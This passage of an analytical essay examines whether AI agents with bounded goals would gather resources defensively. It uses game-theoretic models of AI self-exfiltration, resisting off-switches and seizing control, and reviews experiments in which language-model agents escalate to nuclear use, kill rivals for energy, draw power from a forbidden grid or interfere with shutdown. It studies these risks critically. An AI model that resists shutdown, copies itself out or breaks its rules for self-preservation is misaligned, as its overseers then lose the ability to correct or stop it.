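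**A fixed probability threshold** would make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any result that is good enough, rather than a maximizer. The threshold has to apply to the probability of success, because limiting the outcome alone does not stop the red-car agent. In the model above, an agent that accepts a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 years needs only about 2 units, not 10. If it requires 99%, no amount of resources is enough, and it may keep searching for a way to reach its threshold.

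A threshold also gives the agent no reason to prefer restraint. If two units and two galaxies are both good enough, something else must decide between them. In the discussion under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one commenter points out that an easy way to get a satisfactory result is often to build a helper that maximizes and gathers resources. The helper may then continue after its maker is satisfied. Another commenter replies that a satisficer should not want to become a maximizer if that could leave it below its threshold in future. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the satisficer cares about its later results and can foresee that a helper would endanger them. A threshold alone is therefore weak protection against a very capable agent.

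**A penalty for acting** is the most promising limit in principle, because even a small penalty eventually exceeds the shrinking gains from more safety. Bostrom's example of a machine that checks its 32 paperclips forever explicitly assumes that the machine faces no relevant penalty. The effect depends on what is penalized. An agent that dislikes effort will do less, but as it becomes more capable, it can achieve more with the same effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another of the web pages for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant and never have to work again. For an AI agent, a single self-copying probe would be such a servant.

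If expansion takes little effort, a penalty on effort would restrain the agent only if it applied to everything the agent sets in motion, including resources that its servants gather. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could reliably train such a disposition. They expect penalties for trying too hard to produce a superficial habit that would not last as the AI became more capable and changed itself. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a lazy AI would not object to making itself less lazy if that were easy. They base these predictions on what kinds of planning they think are simple and stable, not on an experiment with a superintelligence, so it remains possible that developers could train the disposition reliably.

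**Risk aversion** can lead an agent to build more defenses as insurance, but it may also deter the agent from gambling on a bid for dominance. Snyder compares Mearsheimer's states to what the political scientist Arnold Wolfers called "hysterical Caesars", who pursue absolute security out of fear.

If the goal is either achieved or not, risk aversion makes no difference, because the agent always prefers the action with the higher probability of success. If the agent values years of safety, moderate risk aversion may not be enough to keep it at 10 units. Suppose it values a safe period by the square root of its length in years, so that a period four times as long is only twice as good. It would still prefer an 80% chance of a billion safe years to the average of 50,000 it would get by staying at 10 units. It would refuse only if extra years added almost no value beyond some point, which amounts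 to a time limit.

### Satisfied but still dangerous

An agent can take everything its neighbors need before it stops accumulating. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with one solar system might choose ours. That would be a negligible share of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars, but it would be everything humans have. The AI would begin on Earth, so Earth's materials would be the easiest to reach. It could also regard humans as rivals for the solar system, or fear that they would build another superintelligence that became a rival.

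Abundant resources elsewhere would not necessarily protect us. Humans have plenty of land but still destroy the forests where chimpanzees live, mostly because they want the land and wood, not because they dislike chimpanzees. They can take the forest without giving up any other land. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could likewise take Earth without giving up the rest of the universe. Sparing Earth would mean giving up little, but the AI would still need a reason to do it.

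The reason might not have to be strong. Thorstad distinguishes two ways an AI's values could lead it to disempower humanity. It might give far too little weight to the harm, or it might value its other goals so much that they outweigh even a serious concern for us. Thorstad argues that existing examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal don't show that either problem would become severe enough to lead to disempowerment. Many involve very simple systems, such as one trained to open chests that learned to collect keys instead. Current language models understand human morality far better than that system did, though understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it.

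A bounded goal makes the second problem less likely if the agent is already safe. If keeping a car red is worth 1 to an agent that already has a 99.9% chance of success, seizing Earth could add at most 0.001, so the agent would leave us alone if it valued our safety at even 0.002. But if the car has to stay red for a million years and the agent still faces a yearly hazard of 20 in a million, its chance of success is almost zero. Extra security could then be worth nearly 1, and valuing our safety at 0.002 would no longer protect us.

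## How do human safeguards and an AI's precautions threaten each other?

People who run a powerful AI system have good reason to want an off switch. It lets them stop the system if its goals prove harmful or if it pursues harmless goals in a harmful way. But an AI whose goal is to protect a car can't repaint it while switched off, so the switch is a hazard to that goal, as are fading paint and passing trucks.

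The AI's own precautions can make it harder to shut down. Suppose each computer site has a 1% chance a year of burning down, and the off-switch has a 1% chance of failing at each site, all independently. If the AI puts a second copy at another site, the chance of losing both to fire in the same year is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that the switch fails to stop at least one copy rises from 1% to about 2%. With 100 copies, the risk of losing them all to fire is negligible, and the chance that the switch fails to stop at least one is about 63%.

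In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) call it "self-exfiltration" when an AI spreads copies of itself over the internet, and suggest that an AI might do this because it foresees that humans will want to shut it off. An outsider could not easily tell these copies from backups made in case of fire. Having its own money and electricity would likewise protect an AI from budget cuts and blackouts, but humans would then lose two gentler ways to restrain it, cutting its funding and cutting its power.

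The AI likewise can't tell from the off switch alone whether its operators would use it only in an emergency or plan to install a better model next month.

### The state of nature

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner against anyone who interfered. Salib and Goldstein call this a "state of nature" because the AI is outside the law's protection.

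One argument is that a company would usually want to replace an AI whose goals only partly match its own, since a system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than one that shares 80%. The AI would rather have the resources that humans spend on goals it doesn't share. The company also bears only part of the risk of a shutdown attempt, because an AI that resisted might retaliate against anyone likely to help the company, possibly all of humanity.

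In the game between humans and an AI, each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make the effects of an attack permanent, since a rival that recovers could strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
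| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is mutual attack, which leaves the two sides with a total of 2,000, compared with 6,000 under peace.

Four assumptions produce these numbers:

- A successful attacker gains the use of resources that the other side would have consumed.
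- Attacks are costly, because they use up weapons, cause collateral damage and risk a counterattack.
- Offense has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be the one defending.
- Two attacks destroy more than one does.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, including the assurance game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a proposed remedy but weaker evidence that conflict would actually happen.

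Suppose attacking a peaceful rival brought only 2,500, because the attack did more damage or was more likely to fail. Peace would then also be an equilibrium, as in any assurance game. Each side would do better to hold back if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

A bounded goal could change the AI's payoffs in this direction, since the red-car AI doesn't value 5,000 units for their own sake. Suppose the chance that its car stays red is 100% if neither side attacks, 95% if only the AI attacks, 50% if both attack, and zero if only the humans attack. The AI then prefers peace if it thinks humans are at least 91% likely to leave it alone.

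But the AI's modest goals don't change the humans' payoffs. If humans still gain 5,000 by replacing a peaceful AI, they will attack whatever it does, and an AI that foresees this will attack too. Peace in this game requires both sides to prefer leaving each other alone.

### Why not strike a deal?

Fear and weapons do not fully explain why anyone fights. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war always brings losses, which both sides could avoid by agreeing beforehand on a similar outcome. He complained that accounts of the security dilemma usually fail to explain what prevents such a deal.

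Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Both prefer a deal that gives A a share *x* if

*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*

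If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 20% of the prize, each expects 40% from war, so both do better with any split that gives A between 40% and 60%. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is what B expects from war. The most B would concede is 1 minus that.) The range is always *d* wide, where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy.

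Two sides can make a deal even over something they can't divide, such as the color of one car. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

### Disputed odds

Bargaining can fail if both sides are too confident. When war would destroy 20% of the prize, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125%. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each wants at least 48% of the prize, so a split can satisfy both. At 70%, each wants at least 56%, and no split can.

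Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of victory. They would have no earlier wars to learn from. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a fight, and researchers have limited insight into how an AI system would pursue its goals. Many people might also assume that an AI could only ever be an obedient tool, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%.

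The two sides could in principle compare what they know, but each may have reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders knew their army's capability much better than the Russians did. Russia would not have believed an announcement alone, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan. An AI that had found a flaw in its operators' security would face the same problem, because demonstrating the flaw would let them fix it.

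### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides agree on the odds today, the odds may soon change. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power relative to humans. Their abilities improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes improve suddenly at particular tasks, and they may help design their own successors.

A preventive attack is one that a side makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose humans would have a 75% chance of winning a war in the first of two rounds, but only a 20% chance in the second. The prize is worth 1 in each round. A war in the first round destroys 20% of the prize in both rounds and gives the winner the rest. By fighting at once, humans can expect

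0.75 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.20

If the humans wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole prize in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round the AI is stronger and can push them down to what they would expect from a war at that point, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Waiting therefore brings them at most 1.16, which is less than they expect from attacking now, so they attack even if the AI offers them the whole first-round prize.

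This calculation assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising side dictates the later terms. Powell instead considers the most generous promise that the rising side could keep. In the second round, the AI would accept no less than it expects to gain from war, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but it could leave humans the remaining 0.36. Waiting could then bring humans 1.36, and they would not attack. If their chance of winning in the first round were 90%, however, fighting would bring them 1.44, and they would attack under either assumption.

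In Powell's general result, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient rivals with no end date, if war would destroy 20% of the prize, a sudden drop of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause a breakdown. If war would destroy half the prize, no drop is large enough to cause one.

In Fearon's account, the weakening side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Both sides may understand each other's motives perfectly, so proof that the AI does not want war would not solve the problem.

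Proof that the AI wanted very little might persuade humans not to fight. Suppose it needed only a tenth of the prize and would never demand more. Humans who knew this could expect 0.9 in each of the two rounds, or 1.8 in total, which is much better than fighting. They would still do better to wait unless they thought it more than 81% likely that the AI was greedy and taking only a tenth in the first round to look modest. But an AI with a small goal may still want a great deal of security, and the surest way to be safe from humans is to be stronger than they are.

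Humans would learn little about whether an AI is greedy from its good behavior during its rise, because even a greedy AI would have an interest in keeping the peace so that it could go on growing. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the rising side in Fearon's and Powell's models has this interest. Goldstein adds that a rising side might still strike early if it expected a preventive attack.

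An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose two sides are evenly matched and war destroys 20% of the prize. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning above 62.5%, each side expects more than half the original prize from a surprise attack, so no split is safe. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put great weight on moving first, they did not conclude that no agreement could keep the peace.

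Powell also discusses a motive for war familiar from the two-period contest, which is that winning ends the need to keep spending on guarding. In the example with equal odds, each side could expect 40% of the prize from fighting. If each side receives half the prize in every round, war becomes attractive once each spends more than a tenth of the prize on guarding, because less than 40% is then left.

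### Bargains over power itself

Some concessions change who would win the next dispute. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that, in Fearon's judgment, both sides clearly wished to avoid.

If an AI accepts an off-switch, humans are in a stronger position in every later disagreement, including disagreements about when to use it. If humans give up the off-switch, they may lose the means to enforce anything else the AI has promised. Goldstein therefore describes bargaining over an off-switch as bargaining over a shift in power, which is unusually hard to settle by compromise.

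Goldstein makes the same argument about an AI's freedom to improve itself. An AI has reason to want this freedom whatever its goal, and humans have reason to refuse it because even limited self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

The theory leaves more room for peace here than Goldstein suggests. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory one side gains also makes it stronger. As long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger side keeps demanding the most that the weaker side will give up without fighting. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might.

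Self-improvement in small, predictable steps could fit the peaceful case, although humans might give up a little more each year under that peace. Sudden improvements would not fit it, and neither would a switch that either works or doesn't. If humans had a 75% chance of winning with the switch and 20% without it, giving it up would lower their chance by 55 percentage points at once.

### Missing focal points

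Even sides that end up fighting usually have an interest in limiting the damage. Goldstein models the choice to hold back as an assurance game. If both sides hold back, the war stays limited and is worth 0.4 to each. If neither does, the result is total war, worth 0.1 to each. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

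Schelling argued that rivals often settle on such limits without discussing them, through focal points, options that stand out to both. For example, people who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. Armies have similarly stopped at coastlines and rivers, spared civilians, or avoided using nuclear weapons.

Many of these limits depend on both sides having something similar to lose. Humans can offer to spare an enemy's cities if the enemy spares theirs, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centers may stand inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Distance might not protect either side. An AI that had learned from human writing would know the usual limits, but it would gain little from a ban on weapons that cannot hurt it, such as biological weapons.

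This seems a weaker cause of conflict than a shift in power. It mainly explains why a war might get worse once it started, and the two sides could deliberately create limits. Fearon thinks that states whose only problem was coordination could easily solve it by talking. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear rivals publish price lists for attacks. Here, a list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

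### What would an AI pay to be rid of the switch?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a paper from January, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every round in which it is running. In each round, humans shut it down for good with probability *p*. The AI values each round at a fraction *γ* of the round before, so a *γ* close to 1 means that it is patient. Taking over costs *C* and the reward for that round, but ends the risk of shutdown forever. The AI gains by taking over if

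*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per round, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 rounds of reward to get rid of the switch. A less patient AI, with *γ* = 0.9, would give up only 3.7 rounds even if the chance of shutdown were 10%.

In this model, taking over does not increase the AI's reward, so the AI resembles the red-car agent, for which each day with a red car counts once. If humans never shut it down, cooperating is worth 100 and taking over is worth at most 99, so its only motive for taking over is the possibility that they will.

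Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The last column below applies the same formulas to a takeover that can fail. The AI gives up only one round's reward to attempt it, but is left with nothing if it fails.

| Chance of shutdown per round | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying for a sure takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None | Never worthwhile |
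| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 82 | 17% |

Human caution can therefore backfire. If humans grow suspicious and become five times as likely to shut the AI down, a gamble that the AI would have taken only with a better than even chance of success becomes worthwhile at about one in six. The AI's greater readiness to gamble then justifies the suspicion. Humans could reduce the danger by promising to shut it down only in emergencies, but the AI would have to believe them.

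Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, there is no peaceful equilibrium, because humans who understand this would shut it down first. If the AI would lose by taking over, peace can be an equilibrium, but only if humans know this. Humans who wrongly suspected a harmless AI might still strike first.

### AIs that would not resist, and AIs that could not lose

The conflict disappears if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators change it or shut it down even when this prevents it from achieving its other goals. Its backups would be harmless too, provided they all obeyed the same off switch. Saklakov models corrigibility as a penalty that the AI's own values attach to seizing control, and shows that a large enough penalty keeps the AI cooperative however often humans use the switch.

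The further ahead the AI looks, the larger the penalty must be. At a 1% chance of shutdown, a penalty worth 50 rounds of reward is enough for the AI with *γ* = 0.99. If *γ* is 0.999, the penalty must exceed 908 rounds, and it grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1. A mild reluctance to resist might therefore restrain an AI with a short-term task but not one that has to keep a car red for thousands of years. Saklakov also cites proofs that planning problems of this general type can be extremely hard to solve, which suggests that checking an AI's incentives exactly may be impractical. But those proofs concern the worst case, and a system designed for inspection could be much easier to check.

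At the other extreme, a far stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein compares this case to a person stepping on an anthill and leaves it out of the analysis, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. A bargaining range always remains, but if the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1% of the prize, humans could bargain for at most 0.2% of it.

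Salib and Goldstein restrict their game to moderately powerful AI systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in trying. They expect the period of moderate power to last longer than many people assume, because even an AI that surpassed humans at every task might still gain from trading with them. If the period is short instead, humans will have little time to make a deal, and the shift in power that tempts them to attack first will be faster.

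## What do experiments with present AI agents show?

Researchers can test parts of this theory by putting existing language models, the systems behind chatbots, into situations where they compete, arm themselves or run short of supplies. Such an experiment is evidence of defensive accumulation only if the agent had a bounded goal, gathered more than its task needed, and did so because of a rival rather than out of habit or by mistake. Several studies meet one or two of these conditions, but none meets all three.

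### Competing for a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station with a few slots. No agent knew how many slots or other agents there were. If demand was within capacity, agents that used the resource gained a point and agents that stayed out lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

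The agents ran on very small language models that might fit in a car or a medical device. Each model only forecast the next round's demand from recent figures, and separate code turned the forecast into a decision. Johnson compared simple agents that flipped independent coins with more sophisticated ones that used different models, learned from their scores or formed groups. The sophisticated agents usually overloaded the resource more often when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never did when there was more room.

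When the resource had a single slot, the group-forming agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, but those that followed their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time. Johnson compares this to *Lord of the Flies*, with some individuals profiting while the group fails. However, most of these wins came from staying out, since an agent could win by using the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds.

The title's claim about intelligence is also broader than the main experiment, because the rules for learning and forming groups were separate from the language models. Johnson does, however, cite a follow-up in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models. The agents could not store the resource or attack one another, so the study is about poor coordination, not defense.

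*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) gave language models a shared resource that they could exhaust, such as a fishery. No model preserved the resource in all five runs of each of the three scenarios. The models did better with the fishery, where they had to track only one quantity, which suggests some of the overuse came from bad planning rather than greed or fear.

### Simulated crises and arms races

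In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of rival nations, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Some also entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar simulation with eight nations, 14 simulated days and 27 possible actions. None of its seven models de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and all were prone to arms races.

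This is the closest that crisis simulations come to defensive accumulation. But a national leader's goals are not clearly bounded. And without a comparison in which a nation has no rivals, we can't tell how much of the arming was a response to rivals.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders privately chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

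In Payne's experiments, understanding the security dilemma was not enough for an agent to escape it reliably. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognized a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign anyway, because it thought backing down would encourage rivals elsewhere.

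The result also depended on the model and the scenario. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and never won. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games. Payne cautions that these scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

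Every game had a winner, so these crises were more like the winner-take-all contest discussed earlier than a dispute that both sides could settle by dividing what was at stake. In that kind of contest, even agents with modest goals arm heavily.

A larger study found much more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

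Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. That is about half the rate Payne found. The rest of the difference may come from having an opponent who responds, from the roles the models played, or from differences between the models.

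Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a state without nuclear weapons should try to get them, which is close to asking whether it should arm for its own safety. At least 99% of each model's answers were no. The models accepted limits on arms less often. GLM, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate with arms control agreements in 72% of answers, and Gemini did so in 69%. The available options may have inflated these rates. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

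The answers were not very stable. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference could reflect the countries' real policies, so it is not necessarily bias.

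Escalation in simulations may not be unique to AI. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models and people faced the same crises, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Do models attack out of fear?

A simpler game can show more clearly what an agent gains by attacking. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play copies of themselves in 320 games. In each period, every agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The agents did not know how long a game could last, except in one version in which they were told it would last ten periods.

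| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that could send public messages | 43% |

In the version with a known length, several models reasoned backward from the end. In the last period there is no future cooperation to lose, so each side should attack. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but all its games with a known end led to war. Although a time limit on an agent's goal reduces its need for security, as the earlier hazard calculations showed, a known end to its relationship with another agent can remove its reason to cooperate.

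The game that Chupilkin calls a security dilemma has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Under the instructions, each agent's best outcome was to attack a rival that did nothing. An agent with that preference is greedy in the sense used here, even if it also fears attack. GPT-5 gave both reasons, writing in one game that attacking would bring its best outcome if others were peaceful and avoid its worst if they were not. If the game had the payoffs of an assurance game, the agents would be security seekers, and any remaining attacks would be better evidence of fear.

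The wars also showed little sign of a spiral. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 began in the first period, before either side had done anything alarming.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes assurance games, under the name stag hunts. The researchers tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each with the structure of a standard game. Each model played against itself, and they counted how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

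| Game | Best joint outcome, average of 15 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 59% | 18% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 31% | 85% | 70% |
| Chicken | 77% | 91% | 91% | 92% |

The game of chicken is named after a contest between drivers heading toward each other. Each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does.

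The stag hunt results are the most relevant to security seekers. An agent in a stag hunt gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, so if it refuses to cooperate, it is probably being cautious or making a mistake. GPT-5.2 cooperated less in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, while Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. A model's willingness to give up a selfish advantage is therefore a poor guide to whether it will trust a partner.

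Mediation, messages and contracts had mixed effects. Telling models that a trusted mediator had recommended actions to both sides raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Chupilkin had found that messages made war less likely. In games of chicken, however, models crashed in 6% of games without messages or contracts, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because a model that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight ahead.

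### Gathering, sharing and fighting over energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models as agents in a grid world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. They received these rules but no instruction to survive.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near a supply and mostly stopped moving, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough. Exploring uses energy and isn't the same as hoarding, but the contrast suggests that models differ in how readily they stop once they have enough.

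The researchers then put two agents side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, both Gemini models attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in 17% of trials.

All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five of six trials to one of six. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

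Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping in it would soon kill them. Several models that had always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed only a third of the time when it was poisoned. The researchers interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that dies on the way also fails to fetch the treasure, so refusing to enter may simply have been sensible.

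The best evidence of an agent gathering more than it needs comes from *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), which tested 11 models in 570 runs. In each run, four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, and each copy used one unit of power per turn. They could draw from a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a power grid serving hospitals and homes. The instructions forbade using the grid and called it a major ethical violation.

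In two of the three versions, every agent started with enough power to survive without taking more. Even in the version with the most power, the four copies of Qwen-2.5-72B together took power from the grid an average of 19.7 times per run, adding about 197 units. The four needed only 52 units in total, which they already had. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid in any version.

Surviving 13 turns is a bounded goal, and Qwen clearly took more than it needed, so this study meets the first two conditions. It does not meet the third. Mohammadi and Yavari describe no action that lets one agent attack or rob another, so a larger stock of power would not have protected anyone. They also did not compare these runs with runs of a lone agent. Qwen might have misjudged how much it needed, copied the others, or treated collecting power as the point of the game.

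In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a motive to keep running or only confusion about which instruction takes priority, the one to finish a task or the one to allow shutdown.

### What the wording does

Language models learn to continue human writing before developers train them to be helpful, so a model told to act as a national leader in a nuclear crisis may act as such a character would in a story or strategy book. This makes it hard to tell whether the model would behave the same way outside the role.

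Payne's models, for example, often generated statements that they had to act before an opportunity passed. Payne counts this as strong support for theories about rising and declining powers, but the models were at least partly repeating their instructions. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and another instruction cast the model as the aggressor.

Prompt wording can have very large effects on agents' behavior. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. In the version of Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment with the most power, Qwen used the forbidden grid 19.7 times per run, but only 1.8 times when the instructions included moral and emotional guidance. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland,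 all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasized coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

Models may also answer questions in a game that they refuse to answer when asked directly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

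Using these experiments to test theories of conflict is also difficult because the models' training data probably includes texts about Schelling, Jervis and backward induction. If a model explains its attack in those terms, it may be applying a theory from its training data, so its behavior is not independent evidence that the theory is true. The explanation may not reveal why the model attacked, either. Chupilkin warns against treating such text as a direct view of a model's reasoning.

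The behavior could still do harm. A model given control of real weapons and told to act as a determined commander could do as much damage by playing the part as by wanting to win. But it is hard to predict from this behavior what the model will do under other instructions. The same is true of peaceful results, since a model that declines nuclear weapons in a multiple-choice test might still gather resources during a long task that never mentions weapons.

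### An experiment that would test defensive accumulation

The table applies the three questions to the main studies.

| Study | Bounded goal? | Gathered more than needed? | Because of a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | No | Nothing to store | No |
| *Cooperate or Collapse* | No | Yes, in many runs | Not separated from poor planning |
| Rivera and colleagues | No | Some models built up arms | Possibly, but no comparison without rivals |
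| Payne | No | Nothing to gather | Escalated against a rival |
| Jensen and colleagues | In some scenarios | Almost never chose to build nuclear weapons | Rivals existed only in the text |
| Chupilkin | No | Nothing to gather | Partly, but attack also paid |
| Cobben and colleagues | In some scenarios | Not measured | Caution likely in stag hunts |
| Masumori and Ikegami | No goal given in most tests | Unclear | Fought over energy when it was scarce |
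| Mohammadi and Yavari | Yes | Yes, in some models | Not shown |

A better test would give an agent a small goal and change only the threat to it. Suppose the agent has to keep one lamp lit for 50 rounds. The lamp uses one unit of energy per round and the agent starts with 50 units. It can collect more, and can spend energy on a wall or on a weapon. Its score depends only on whether the lamp stays lit. Researchers would then compare four situations:

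| Situation | Danger to an unprotected lamp | What extra gathering would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is alone | None | Habit, or a misunderstanding of the task |
| The agent is alone, but there are storms | 2% per round | Ordinary precaution |
| A neighbor cannot reach the lamp | None | Imitation or competitiveness |
| A neighbor might attack the lamp | 2% per round | Defense against a rival |

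With a 2% risk per round, an unprotected lamp would last all 50 rounds only 36% of the time, so the agent would have a good reason to build a wall. If it gathered more when the neighbor could attack than when the neighbor could not, the experiment would meet all three conditions. Comparing the agent's responses to the neighbor and to the storms would show whether it reacts more strongly to a rival than to an equally dangerous accident.

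Researchers could test for a spiral by setting the neighbor's stockpile at different levels and measuring how the agent responds. As in Richardson's equations, two such agents' stockpiles would eventually level off if each agent added 5 units in response to 10 extra units in the other's stockpile, but would keep growing if each added 12. Researchers could then pair two agents to check this prediction and see whether they built walls or weapons.

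They would need to repeat the test with different wordings, including one that mentions neither war nor survival, and with a realistic computing task in place of the lamp. Six trials per condition would be too few, because researchers would need about 80 to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of agents that overgather. They would also have to repeat the work as models change. Companies withdrew two of the 15 models in Cobben and colleagues' study before the team could rerun its tests.

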